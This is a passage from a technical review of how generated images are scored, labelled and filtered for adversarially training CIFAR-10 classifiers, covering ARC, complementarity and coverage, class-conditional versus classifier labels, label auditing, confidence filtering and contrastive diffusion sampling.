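ARC ranks all seven generators correctly. A score unrelated to robustness would do this once in 5,040 cases, so chance is a poor explanation. ARC also does better than FID when the classifiers are trained and tested without attacks. Its rank correlation with their accuracy is about 0.82, compared with 0.21 for FID. Its main error is ranking StyleGAN above E2GAN and WGAN-ALP, whose images led to slightly higher accuracy.

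ARC can be used to rank generators, but the size of a difference in ARC does not predict how much robust accuracy will change. From DDPM to StyleGAN, ARC rises by 0.26 and robust accuracy falls by 8.1 points. From StyleGAN to WGAN-ALP, ARC rises by 0.77, but robust accuracy falls by only 1.5 points.

The budgets are probably in steps of 1/255, since Sehwag and colleagues also used a discriminator with a budget of 0.25/255 to score single images. If the budgets were L-infinity distances on a scale from 0 to 1, ARC could not exceed 0.25, because a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey. On the first reading, DDPM's ARC of 0.06 is tiny. If the best discriminator's accuracy fell linearly from 98.3%, it would reach 50% at about 0.25/255, a quarter of the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. The same calculation gives about 6/255 for DiffBigGAN.

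The two-layer network's results complicate the case against ordinary discriminators. Sehwag and colleagues write that even shallow networks separate synthetic from real images with over 90% accuracy, but the two-layer network reached only 59.1% on DDPM's images. This test picks out DDPM as the best generator by a wide margin, which FID did not do. Across all seven generators, though, its rank correlation with robust accuracy is only 0.43, the same as FID's. A very small discriminator might work as a quick first check, but it would have ranked WGAN-ALP last instead of third.

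Wrong labels may not be why FID ranks the GANs poorly. ARC does not use labels either, yet it correctly places the three BigGAN versions below WGAN-ALP and E2GAN. Differences in the images alone may therefore explain the BigGAN versions' poor results, although labelling errors could still contribute.

All this evidence comes from seven generators and one dataset, and the researchers who designed the measure also tested it. CelebA would be a useful second case, because GAN and diffusion images led to almost the same robust accuracy there. If ARC predicts robustness in general, the two generators should have similar ARC values on CelebA, but Sehwag and colleagues report ARC only for CIFAR-10.

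### What a low ARC leaves open

The distribution-shift penalty is at most W, and W is at least four times ARC, so the two theorems do not connect ARC to the loss of robustness. If ARC is high, W must be large, but the penalty may still be small. A low ARC does not limit the penalty, because W may still be large.

ARC can be much smaller than the Wasserstein distance. Suppose the real images of a single class lie at the whole-number positions from 0 to 99 on a line, and the generated ones lie at those from 1 to 100. The Wasserstein distance is 1, because the smallest average move that turns one set into the other is one position. But the two sets share 99 of their 100 positions, so even without an attack the best discriminator is right only 50.5% of the time. An attack that can move each image by 0.5 removes this advantage. ARC is therefore 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025, and four times ARC is 0.01,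 a hundredth of the Wasserstein distance.

A more practical problem is that ARC ignores labels. A generator that makes perfect images but labels every cat as a truck and every truck as a cat would have an ARC of zero, yet a classifier trained on its images would get every real cat and truck wrong. The conditional Wasserstein distance does reflect the error, because it has to match real cats with pictures of trucks. Anyone who uses ARC to judge a labelled set therefore has to check the labels separately.

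ARC also takes a lot of compute. Each discriminator trains for 100 epochs of 391 steps, or 39,100 steps, and three repeats bring this to 117,300 steps per budget. Standard classifier training in the same work takes 200 epochs with the same network and batch size, which is 78,200 steps if an epoch there is also 391 steps. A curve with five budgets would then take about seven and a half times as much compute as training one classifier on the images and attacking it, or two and a half times as much with a single repeat.

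A trial run with a small classifier is therefore usually better, since it measures robust accuracy directly and reveals bad labels. ARC has an advantage when the images have no labels yet, and its discriminators can be reused to score individual images.

### Complementarity and coverage

The measures that Gowal and colleagues proposed use an existing Inception network and need no further training. They are the nearest-neighbour statistics from the comparison of VDVAE, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and DDPM. Complementarity measures how the generated images' nearest neighbours divide among training, test and generated images, ideally a third each. To measure coverage, they search the training set and the test set separately for each generated image's nearest neighbour, then calculate the share of each set's images that were found at least once. All the searches use 10,000 images of each kind, with the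 classes equally represented. Before the searches, a principal component analysis fitted to the real images reduces each image's 2,048 Inception features to 100 values.

A generator's coverage should be compared with that of real training images, which cover 52.27% of the test set. Full coverage is unrealistic. Even if every test image were equally likely to be chosen, 10,000 choices would reach only about 63% of the 10,000 test images, because some would be chosen more than once.

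The table compares three generators with mixup and two other ways of altering training images. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen standard alterations. All values are percentages.

| Images | Nearest is a training image | Nearest is a test image | Nearest is from the same set | Training set covered | Test set covered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
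| DDPM | 29.29 | 29.17 | 41.54 | 49.07 | 49.10 |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13 | 27.22 | 44.65 | 50.16 | 48.29 |
| BigGAN | 14.97 | 14.81 | 70.22 | 38.86 | 39.06 |
| mixup | 90.34 | 3.91 | 5.75 | 90.43 | 45.61 |
| CutMix | 60.30 | 7.40 | 32.30 | 66.05 | 45.63 |
| RandAugment | 61.23 | 8.85 | 29.92 | 65.51 | 45.78 |

Coverage is misleading unless it is read together with how close the generated images lie to the training and test sets. The altered images cover more of the test set than BigGAN images do, but such alterations did not help robust training, while BigGAN images helped a little. The altered images also lie much closer to training images than to test images, whereas BigGAN images are equally close to both. Gowal and colleagues give no rule for combining the two measures into one score.

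Even with the Gaussian samples included, test-set coverage ranks the five generators in the same order as robust accuracy, and so does the share of neighbours from the same set. A score unrelated to robustness would match this order once in 120 cases. But the difference between DDPM and StyleGAN2 is small enough that choosing a different 10,000 images could reverse it, and training-set coverage already ranks these two in the opposite order.

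The other generators rank in the same order without Inception features. Using features from LPIPS, a measure trained to match human judgements of image similarity, Gowal and colleagues found test-set coverage of 43.80% for DDPM, 38.89% for BigGAN, 23.69% for VDVAE and 16.39% for the Gaussian samples.

Copying is harder to detect than Gowal and colleagues suggest. They write that if a generator memorised the training set, all the neighbours would be training images. This would be true only if every copy came from the 10,000 training images in the sample. If a generator copied at random from all 50,000, only a fifth of its images would exactly match a sampled training image, and some would match other generated copies. If the remaining neighbours split evenly, the shares would be roughly 40% training, 22% test and 38% generated. Memorisation would therefore appear as a gap between the training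 and test shares, and a gap of around 18 points would already mean complete memorisation. A separate search for exact or near copies among all 50,000 training images would be a more sensitive test.

Like ARC, complementarity and coverage do not take labels into account. But they require much less compute, only 30,000 passes through Inception and a nearest-neighbour search, so there is little reason not to calculate them.

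### Later tests and other measures

*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later compared complementarity and coverage with FID and Inception Score, but its experiment cannot show which of them is best. The researchers made eight sets of 50,000 images with one DDPM, varying the number of sampling steps and using either the original sampler, which adds fresh noise at each step, or a deterministic one. On each set they trained a robust autoencoder, a network that cleans an image before it passes to a large pre-trained classifier. They then trained only the classifier's last layer, on real CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracy on real test images under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

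| Sampler | Steps | FID | Test set covered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deterministic | 100 | 9.46 | 25.33% | 30.91% |
| Deterministic | 25 | 16.99 | 22.82% | 26.70% |
| Original | 250 | 29.96 | 20.14% | 29.30% |
| Original | 175 | 36.52 | 18.96% | 31.80% |
| Original | 150 | 44.70 | 17.73% | 9.49% |
| Original | 120 | 61.41 | 15.15% | 8.10% |
| Original | 110 | 69.47 | 13.75% | 7.37% |
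| Original | 100 | 76.47 | 12.56% | 7.40% |

Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line between each measure and robust accuracy. The fits explained between 69.9% and 75.9% of the variation, with little difference between measures. Such similar results were almost inevitable, because FID, Inception Score, complementarity and coverage all put the eight sets in the same order. An experiment to find the best predictor of robustness would need sets that the measures rank differently, such as StyleGAN2 and DDPM images.

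The relationship is also closer to a threshold than to a straight line. Robust accuracy drops from 31.80% to 9.49% between 175 and 150 steps, while FID and coverage change only moderately. Among the four best sets, the one with the worst score on every measure gave the highest robust accuracy. The measures separated usable images from very poor ones but did not rank the usable sets by robust accuracy. The method differs from ordinary adversarial training of a classifier, which may therefore have a different threshold or none.

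*On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022) brings robustness into an image score in another way. It proposes R-FID, which uses the FID formula but replaces Inception with an adversarially trained version. This is meant to stop small pixel changes from distorting the score and to make it more sensitive to visible flaws. Like ARC, R-FID should ignore faint traces that an attacker could easily hide. Once trained, the network stays fixed, so scoring needs only one forward pass per image. Testing whether R-FID ranks the seven generators better than ordinary FID would require the same training runs.

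All these measures treat closeness to real images as the goal, which may be wrong for some kinds of robustness. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) replaces the textures of generated images with those of other pictures, which makes FID worse. Classifiers trained only on generated TinyImageNet images were most robust to corruptions such as noise and blur when all the training images had new textures, and most accurate on unmodified images when 80% of the training images did. These results do not carry over directly to adversarial attacks. For those, the argument against exact imitation is mainly theoretical, as in the linear example by Ouyang and colleagues, where the best generated classes have different means from the real ones.

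## Class-conditional sampling or labels from a classifier

ARC, complementarity and coverage don't account for the labels of generated images. A label is either the class that the user requested from the generator (class-conditional sampling) or the class that a classifier predicts for the finished image (unconditional sampling).

On CIFAR-10, labelling EDM images with the classes requested from the generator gave about 0.9 points higher robust accuracy than labelling them with a classifier. In a comparison of seven older generators, the labelling method changed along with the generator, so the apparent advantage of classifier labels there may come from the generators instead.

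### Where wrong labels come from

A class-conditional generator is trained on images together with their classes. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) describes diffusion models in which each block of the network rescales and shifts its internal features by amounts that depend on the noise level and the class. The same noise can therefore turn into a cat or a dog, depending on the class requested. Conditional GANs use the class in a similar way, and their discriminators are often also trained to detect whether an image matches its class.

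A requested label is wrong when the picture shows something else. If a generator with ten equally requested classes ignores one request in ten and draws a random class instead, 9% of the labels are wrong. But among the pictures that look like cats, 91% have the label "cat" and only 1% have each of the other labels. With enough images, a classifier can learn the right label because it is by far the most common one.

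A classifier's mistakes follow a pattern. If it mistakes white cats for dogs, nearly every white cat in the synthetic set is labeled "dog", and a new classifier trained on that set learns the same mistake. Generating more images does not help. Real generators can also make systematic mistakes, for example by producing dogs for many cat requests, so labeling each image with the requested class is not always safer.

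The theory of Gowal and colleagues assumes a labeller that is right about every realistic image, which neither method can guarantee.

### Classifier guidance

A classifier can also steer the sampling itself. Dhariwal and Nichol call this classifier guidance. At each step, the sampler has to draw a slightly less noisy image $x_t$, given the current image $x_{t+1}$ and the requested class y. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the new image is

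$$p(x_t\mid x_{t+1},y)=Z\,p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{t+1})\,p_\phi(y\mid x_t).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the diffusion model, which does not need to know about classes, and $p_\phi$ is a classifier trained on noisy images. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Sampling from this formula exactly is too hard, so the method uses an approximation:

1. The diffusion model describes the next image by a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ.
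2. When the steps are small, Σ is small too, and close to μ the logarithm of $p_\phi(y\mid x_t)$ is almost linear. Its gradient there is g.
3. Adding a linear term to the logarithm of a Gaussian moves its mean by Σg and leaves its covariance unchanged.

The sampler therefore draws the next image from a Gaussian with mean μ + sΣg and covariance Σ, where s is the guidance scale. Bayes' rule corresponds to s = 1, and larger values push the image harder towards the class.

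Multiplying the gradient by s has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the power s. If the classifier gives one possible cat picture a probability of 0.9 and a more unusual one 0.6, guidance at s = 1 favours the first by a factor of 1.5. At s = 10, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the unusual cat almost disappears from the set. Raising s therefore makes the labels more reliable but the images less varied.

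Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could increase the scale of the classifier's gradient by an order of magnitude without producing adversarial examples. A large scale might have produced them instead of better pictures, because an attacker also changes images by following a classifier's gradient.

Strong guidance is risky for robust training because generated images help most when they show something the training set lacks. Gowal et al., Sehwag et al. and Wang et al. do not compare guidance scales, so a user cannot learn from their results how much guidance is too much.

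### How accurate a labeller has to be

To test the effect of labelling errors, Gowal and colleagues labelled one million DDPM images with ordinary classifiers of different accuracy, then trained robust classifiers on the labelled images. Robust accuracy rose with the accuracy of the labeller, but even a labeller that was wrong about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images gave better results than using no generated images.

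| Training images | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real images only | 54.44% | 57.14% |
| With DDPM images, labeller 74.47% accurate | 58.15% | 59.83% |
| With DDPM images, labeller 95.68% accurate | 60.73% | 63.58% |

With the weak labeller, the smaller network kept 59% of the robustness gain and the larger one kept 42%. Larger networks can fit wrong labels more closely, which might explain the difference, but two networks are too few to establish a trend.

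These percentages assume that the second and third rows differ only in the labeller. Gowal and colleagues do not state what share of the training data was real when they used the weak labeller. If they used only generated images, the WRN-28-10 result should be compared with the 58.43% it reached when trained on DDPM images alone. The weak labels would then have lowered the result by only 0.28 points instead of 2.58. The larger drop is more plausible, because a classifier that never sees a correct label from the real training set should copy many of the labeller's mistakes.

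If the weak labeller was as accurate on DDPM images as on test images, about 745,000 of the million labels were right. That is about 15 times the number of images in the original training set. Mixing in real images also lowers the share of wrong labels. If 40% of a batch were real, about 15% of its labels would be wrong. The linear theory of Xing and colleagues supports this reasoning.

DDPM images also improved robustness on CIFAR-100, even though the classifier that labelled them was only 79.98% accurate on the test images.

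Once a labeller is already accurate, further gains in its accuracy seem to matter less. Sehwag and colleagues used a labeller that was 99.0% accurate and Gowal and colleagues used one that was 95.68% accurate, but their DDPM images led to almost the same robust accuracy. The two groups used different networks and training settings, which could hide a small benefit from the better labels.

### Seven generators sorted by the source of their labels

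The table sorts the seven generators in Sehwag et al. by clean accuracy after ordinary training and shows where each generator's labels came from.

| Generator | Labels | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| DDPM | classifier | 94.8% |
| E2GAN | classifier | 92.7% |
| WGAN-ALP | classifier | 92.3% |
| StyleGAN | requested | 91.2% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | requested | 87.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | requested | 86.7% |
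| NDA | requested | 84.9% |

All three sets labeled by a classifier did better than all four sets labeled with the requested class, with average accuracies of 93.3% and 87.6%. If the source of the labels were unrelated to accuracy, a separation this complete would occur by chance in 1 of 35 cases.

Wrong labels in the class-conditional sets would explain this pattern. They would also explain why WGAN-ALP did better than StyleGAN, even though WGAN-ALP's FID is more than four times as high. StyleGAN's images may look more realistic but match their labels less often.

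The table can't isolate the effect of the labels, because the generators differ in much more than their labels. The only diffusion model is in the unconditional group, and three of the four class-conditional generators are versions of BigGAN. A weakness of BigGAN images, such as low variety, would lower three of the four class-conditional results at once, so the one-in-35 calculation overstates the evidence. BigGAN's poor ARC values, which do not depend on labels, also suggest that the problem is in the images.

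The separation is less complete for robust accuracy, where StyleGAN images with requested labels did better than images from WGAN-ALP and E2GAN. If requested labels are the main weakness of the StyleGAN set, they did less harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

### EDM with and without requested classes

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of sampling within one generator family, so their result should be stronger evidence than the table of seven generators. They repeated their sampling-step experiment with an unconditional version of EDM and labelled its images with a WRN-28-10 that had 96.15% test accuracy.

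| Sampling steps | Labels | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | requested | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
| 5 | classifier | 37.78 | 88.00% | 57.19% |
| 10 | requested | 2.477 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| 10 | classifier | 2.637 | 89.40% | 61.92% |
| 20 | requested | 1.824 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 | classifier | 1.963 | 89.76% | 62.45% |
| 40 | requested | 1.883 | 91.03% | 63.03% |
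| 40 | classifier | 2.011 | 89.44% | 62.24% |

Requested classes gave better results at all eight numbers of sampling steps tested, raising robust accuracy by 0.59 to 0.93 points and clean accuracy by 0.92 to 1.69 points. These gains are well above the spread between identical training runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Sampling in 20 steps took only about 1% longer with requested classes.

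Part of the advantage of class-conditional sampling comes from the images themselves, because knowing the class makes the generator's task easier. FID was lower with class-conditional sampling at every number of steps. Among the class-conditional sets, one with an FID of 1.883 gave 63.03% robust accuracy and one with an FID of 2.477 gave 62.81%. By interpolation, a class-conditional set with an FID of 1.963 would reach about 63.0%. The unconditional set with that FID reached 62.45%, so FID leaves more than half of the 0.9-point difference unexplained.

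Wrong labels may not explain the rest either. The researchers kept only the unconditional images that the classifier labelled with the highest confidence, and such labels are usually more accurate than average. They scored the class-conditional images with the same classifier and kept the top fifth. They do not say whether the score was the classifier's confidence in the requested class or in its top prediction. Only confidence in the requested class would remove images that clearly contradict their labels. The experiment therefore supports using requested classes as labels within the full procedure, but it does not measure how many labels were wrong in either set.

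For sets of more than one million images, Wang and colleagues labelled each image with the class they had requested, without checking it. Training on five million of these images gave 64.05% robust accuracy, compared with 63.35% for the one million selected images. Unchecked labels clearly did not ruin the larger set, though its size may have made up for some wrong labels. The group's best result, 70.69% with a WRN-70-16, also came from training on unchecked labels, with 50 million images.

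Comparisons between studies do not show that requesting classes helps most on CIFAR-100, even though a classifier labels one in five images wrongly there. Sehwag and colleagues requested classes from a DDPM, and their WRN-34-10 reached 31.2% robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues and Rebuffi and colleagues used unconditional DDPM images with a classifier's labels, and their WRN-28-10 models reached 30.81% and 32.06%, respectively. The training settings differ, but all three results are well below the 35.65% reached with EDM images. The newer generator probably contributed more to that improvement than the requested classes did.

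### Soft labels

An image that looks half like a cat and half like a dog has no single right label. A soft label spreads the probability over several classes, for example 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog. A labelling classifier already calculates these probabilities, but a hard label keeps only the most likely class. In class-conditional sampling, the label is the class requested from the generator, so it comes without probabilities.

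Label smoothing is a simpler method that works with both kinds of label. In its usual form, it takes a share λ of the probability away from the named class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and λ = 0.1, the named class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. Wang and colleagues tested five values with one million EDM images:

| Smoothing λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
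|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 90.40% | 62.83% |
| 0.1 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 0.2 | 91.23% | 63.27% |
| 0.3 | 91.06% | 63.12% |
| 0.4 | 90.82% | 62.87% |

A small amount of smoothing improved robust accuracy, but the gain was gone at λ = 0.4. The imaginary generator that ignores one request in ten also gives average labels of 0.91 and 0.01. A low rate of random labelling errors may therefore be fairly harmless, although such errors make a set noisier than smoothing does.

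Smoothing can help even when every label is right, by making a classifier less overconfident, so the experiment does not show that smoothing corrects wrong labels. Smoothing also gives all wrong classes the same probability, so an ambiguous image labelled "cat" gets as much probability for "truck" as for "dog". A labeller's own probabilities would indicate which wrong classes are more plausible, but they would also pass on its systematic mistakes.

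### Auditing the labels of a set

Three checks can reveal most labelling problems before training starts.

**Class balance.** Counting the images in each class before any rebalancing shows whether a classifier-labelled set is balanced. In a million samples, the share of a class that should make up 10% varies by only about 0.03 percentage points by chance, so a share of 10.5% is a real imbalance. Either the generator produces that class too often or the classifier assigns that label too often. Running the classifier on the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 images per class, helps to tell which.

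Gowal and colleagues drew DDPM images until each class had 100,000. These equal counts can hide labelling errors. If the classifier labels some cats as dogs, further sampling fills the cat class but leaves the mislabelled cats among the dogs. A class-conditional set has equal counts by design, so it is more useful to measure how often a classifier recognises the images of each class.

Labeling the images again with two classifiers of different design, neither of which supplied the original labels, helps estimate how many of those labels are wrong. If a classifier disagrees with the original labels on a share d of the images and is wrong on a share e, then between d − e and d + e of the original labels are wrong. With 12% disagreement and a 4% error rate, that is between 8% and 16%. The range is only a guide because the classifier's error rate may be higher on generated images than on test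 images.

The label is probably wrong if both classifiers agree on a different one. Even if both agree with the label, it may be wrong, because classifiers trained on the same 50,000 photographs tend to make the same mistakes.

People can estimate how many labels are wrong by checking a random sample by hand. They view enlarged images without the labels and choose a class or "unclear". Mixing in some real test images shows how often the people themselves are wrong, which matters at 32×32 pixels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 400 images estimates that rate to within about two percentage points.

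Checking a larger share of the doubtful images makes better use of people's time. Suppose the two classifiers disagree on 6% of the images. People check 200 of these and find half of the labels wrong, then check 1,000 of the others and find 1% wrong. The estimated error rate for the whole set is 0.06 × 50% + 0.94 × 1%, or about 3.9%. At five seconds per image, checking all 1,200 takes 100 minutes.

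Classifiers kept much of their robustness even when the labeller was wrong a quarter of the time, so an error rate of a few per cent is no reason to reject a synthetic set. Errors concentrated in one pair of classes deserve more attention than the same number spread over all ten, because adding samples will not average them out. Comparing a small robust classifier trained on the original labels with one trained on corrected labels shows whether the errors matter.

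## Filtering by classifier confidence and other scores

A generator can produce far more images than a classifier needs, so researchers often generate a surplus and keep only part of it. They usually choose images by how confident an ordinary classifier is in its label. Two groups used this filter in influential experiments, but neither compared it with randomly choosing the same number of images. Other researchers tested two alternatives, selecting images with a robust discriminator and changing the sampling itself, and these raised robust accuracy by at most about 0.7 points.

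### The confidence filter

Gowal and colleagues adapted the filter from Carmon and colleagues, who in 2019 had used it to pick extra training images from a large collection of real photographs. For a generator it works as follows:

1. Draw 5 million images.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on each image. The probability of its most likely class is the image's score.
3. Sort the images of each class by score.
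4. Keep the 100,000 with the highest scores in each class, which gives a balanced set of one million.

Because the filter keeps the same number of images from each class, it is stricter for classes with more generated images. If the generator produces 800,000 truck images and 300,000 cat images, a filter that keeps 100,000 per class accepts one in eight truck images and one in three cat images.

Gowal and colleagues filtered the images from BigGAN and VDVAE in this way but not those from StyleGAN2 and DDPM, so filtering could have affected their comparison of generators. It is unlikely to have changed which generator did best, because DDPM images raised robust accuracy by 4.7 points more than BigGAN images did, and filtering would have had to reduce BigGAN's gain by that much to explain the gap.

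The mismatch matters more for explaining DDPM's success. The nearest-neighbour statistics, which suggested that BigGAN and VDVAE images lack variety, come from the filtered sets, so the filter rather than the generators may have caused some of that lack.

### Why the filter lowered one FID and raised another

The same filter brought VDVAE images closer to the real ones by FID and moved BigGAN images further away.

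| Generator | FID before | FID after | IS before | IS after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VDVAE | 36.88 | 26.44 | 6.03 | 6.88 |
| BigGAN | 11.07 | 13.78 | 9.71 | 9.73 |

This can happen because the filter can change the two terms of FID in opposite directions. If the generator makes many bad images, removing the least recognisable ones usually brings the average features closer to those of real images. But it also leaves a less varied set, which can increase the difference in variation between the synthetic and real images.

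Suppose a single feature measures how typical an image is of its class, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real images. Two generators produce images with the same standard deviation but means of −2 and −0.5. If the feature is Gaussian, keeping only the fifth of each generator's images with the highest values raises the mean by 1.4 standard deviations and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.47.

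- For the poor generator, the mean moves from −2 to −0.6. The squared differences add up to 4 before the filter and 0.36 + 0.28 = 0.64 after it.
- For the better generator, the mean moves from −0.5 to 0.9, past the real mean. The sum rises from 0.25 to 0.81 + 0.28 = 1.09.

The Inception Scores fit this account. VDVAE's score rose clearly while BigGAN's hardly changed, so the filter probably removed many unrecognisable VDVAE images. However, the filter also balances the classes, and Gowal and colleagues do not separate the two effects. If VDVAE generates some classes too often, balancing alone would lower its FID.

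The filter could also explain why DDPM images have a higher FID in the earlier paper by Rebuffi and colleagues (6.84) than in the later one (3.15). The earlier paper describes filtering every generator's images, and a filter that raised BigGAN's FID could have raised DDPM's as well. The later paper gives 3.15 for both the DDPM model and the final image set, so that figure may be the model's own score. If the classifier was in fact trained on filtered DDPM images, the comparison with BigGAN and VDVAE was fairer than the later paper suggests.

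### Whether confidence filtering improves robustness

Wang and colleagues used the same filter for their sets of one million EDM images, keeping the top fifth of each class for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They did not filter their larger sets, or any of their images for SVHN and TinyImageNet.

They report no test of the filter, but their results for different amounts of data suggest it isn't very valuable. Robust accuracy rose by 0.70 points from one million filtered images to five million unfiltered ones, and by another 0.14 points with ten million. If the filter mattered a lot, accuracy should have stalled when they stopped using it. But the number of images changed at the same time, so the filter may still have helped a little.

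For someone who has already generated five million images, this result favours keeping all of them. Doing so doesn't lengthen training, because Wang and colleagues fix the number of images per epoch regardless of the size of the set.

Sehwag and colleagues came closest to a direct test, using a much milder filter. They labelled DDPM images with several classifiers and found that up to 10% of the images received different labels. Some of these images were of poor quality or hard even for a person to classify. They discarded an image only if two classifiers chose different classes and both were less than 90% confident, which raised robust accuracy by 0.1 points. They also tried thresholds of 50% and 75%, which discard fewer images, but 90% gave the best result.

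A gain of 0.1 points is no larger than the usual difference between training runs. The filter also differs from the one above in that it removes a small number of doubtful images instead of keeping only the most confident fifth. None of these three groups has therefore isolated the effect of confidence filtering on robust accuracy. That would require training the same classifier on two sets of images from one generator, one filtered and one randomly sampled, with the same size and class balance.

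### Selection by synthetic score

Sehwag and colleagues did run such a comparison for another score. They took a robust discriminator, trained to tell real images from generated ones under attack, and defined the synthetic score of an image x as

$$s(x)=\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}_\varepsilon}\sigma(x+\delta).$$

Low scores mark the best images only if σ is the discriminator's probability that an image is generated. The paper's formula for the discriminator's accuracy uses the opposite convention, in which 1 means real, so anyone implementing the score should check the direction. The score is a minimum over perturbations within a budget of 0.25/255, so it uses the one that makes the image seem most real to the discriminator. An image scores low if a change this small is enough to make it pass as real.

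They sorted 6 million DDPM images by score into ten groups of 600,000, then trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the real CIFAR-10 images. Groups with lower scores gave higher robust accuracy, with a difference of up to 4 points between the best and worst groups.

This result may partly reflect the mix of classes. If generated trucks are easier for the discriminator to recognise than generated cats, the groups with high scores will contain too many trucks. Sehwag and colleagues do not mention balancing the classes within groups.

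The main experiments compared 10 million random images with the 10 million that scored lowest out of 15 million.

| Network and norm | Random images | Selected images | Gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18, L-infinity | 55.6% | 55.7% | 0.1 |
| WRN-34-10, L-infinity | 60.3% | 60.6% | 0.3 |
| ResNet-18, L2 | 74.0% | 74.4% | 0.4 |
| WRN-34-10, L2 | 77.1% | 77.8% | 0.7 |

Selection did better in all four cases. This would happen by chance about once in 16 times if selection had no effect, so the evidence for a small benefit is moderate. Clean accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +0.3 points. The paper's text gives average gains of 0.5 and 0.2 points and labels both as L-infinity results, but the 0.5-point gain is for L2.

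The gains can be this small despite a 4-point gap between the extreme groups because a random set is already mostly good, and a set that keeps two thirds of the images still includes many average ones. If robust accuracy falls steadily down the ranking, by 4 points from the middle of the best group to the middle of the worst, it falls by 4.4 points over the whole ranking. This is because the two positions are 90% of the ranking apart. The average image is halfway down the ranking in a random set and a third of the way down in the best two thirds. The difference is a sixth of the ranking, or about 0.7 points.

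The measured gain for the ResNet-18 in the L-infinity norm was even smaller, at 0.1 points. This may be because only the worst images do real harm. If nine groups were equally good and the tenth were 4 points worse, removing the tenth would add about 0.4 points by the same calculation. Good images may also make up for bad ones in the same set, which can't happen in a group of only bad images.

Repetition could also have widened the gap between the groups. In Sehwag and colleagues' standard settings, a classifier sees about 10 million generated images during training, so it would see each image once in a set of 10 million but about 17 times in a group of 600,000.

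Stricter selection should help more, but it requires generating many more images. By the same straight-line estimate, using the best tenth would gain about 2 points over a random choice. Keeping 10 million such images would mean generating 100 million, which would take more than three months of DDPM sampling. Even their milder selection required 5 million extra images, or about five days of sampling. EDM would make strict selection more practical because, at 20 steps on four A100 GPUs, it could generate 100 million images in about nine days.

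### The case against confident images

A confidence filter keeps images that the labelling classifier labels with high confidence. These tend to be clear views of typical objects, far from the boundaries between classes. The filter is more likely to discard an unusual cat that looks a little like a dog, although that image may show something missing from the 50,000 real photographs.

Easy images also have less influence on training. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the score of the correct class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives that class. If p is 0.99 under attack, the size is 0.01, and if p is 0.6, it is 0.4, which is forty times as large.

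The filtered BigGAN images are consistent with this criticism, since they were much easier to classify robustly than real photographs. But BigGAN may produce easy images even without a filter, so this result does not show how much the filter contributed.

An image that is easy for an ordinary classifier may still be hard to defend against an attacker. The ordinary classifier that Wang and colleagues used for scoring correctly classifies 96.15% of the CIFAR-10 test images. A robust classifier trained with their one million filtered images withstands attacks on 63.35%. On at least 32.8% of the test images, therefore, the ordinary classifier is right and the robust one is wrong under attack. A confidence filter mainly removes images that look ambiguous, and it may leave many that are hard to classify robustly.

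Low confidence can also signal a wrong label, and wrong labels do more harm than missing variety if they are frequent and follow a pattern. This favours removing the least trustworthy images, as Sehwag and colleagues did with their two classifiers, over keeping only those classified with the most confidence. The milder filter removes many doubtful labels and keeps most of the variety.

### Steering the sampler with a contrastive loss

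Instead of discarding finished images, Ouyang and colleagues change the sampling so that more of the images are useful. Their theory predicts that classes further apart are better for training a simple linear classifier. If the generated class means are ±cμ, where ±μ are the real ones, this number of generated images is enough to bring robust error down to 0.1% under their assumptions:

$$\tilde n\;\ge\;\frac{288\,n}{c}\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

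Here n is the number of real images and d is the number of values in each image. Doubling c doubles the distance between the classes and halves the number of generated images required.

A simulation with Gaussian data showed the same trend. With ten generated samples and no real ones, average robust accuracy was 46.1% at c = 0.5, 65.6% at c = 1 and 76.0% at c = 1.5. Ten samples from the real distribution gave 68.4%. Wider separation helped much less with 100 samples, where accuracy was 83.4% at c = 1.5 and 82.4% at c = 1.

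To separate real image classes, the method uses a contrastive loss, which is low when an image's features resemble those of a chosen partner and differ from those of the other images in the batch. One version, called InfoNCE, is

$$\ell(x_a,x_p)=-\log\frac{\exp\big(f(x_a)^\top f(x_p)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k\neq a}\exp\big(f(x_a)^\top f(x_k)/\tau\big)}.$$

The network f turns an image into a list of features, x_a is the current image, and x_p is its partner. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images. The sampler then works like this:

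1. Start with a batch of images of pure noise.
2. At each step, let the diffusion model estimate the noise in every image.
3. Choose a partner for each image and compute the gradient of the contrastive loss with respect to that image.
4. Multiply the gradient by a strength λ and add it to the noise estimate:

$$\Delta_t=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\ell(x_t,x_p)$$

5. Remove noise as usual, with Δ_t in place of the original estimate. Subtracting the added gradient lowers the contrastive loss, so the images move apart.
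6. Repeat until no noise is left.

This works with an already trained diffusion model. The sampler can be DDPM's original one or DDIM, which is faster because it uses the same network in fewer steps.

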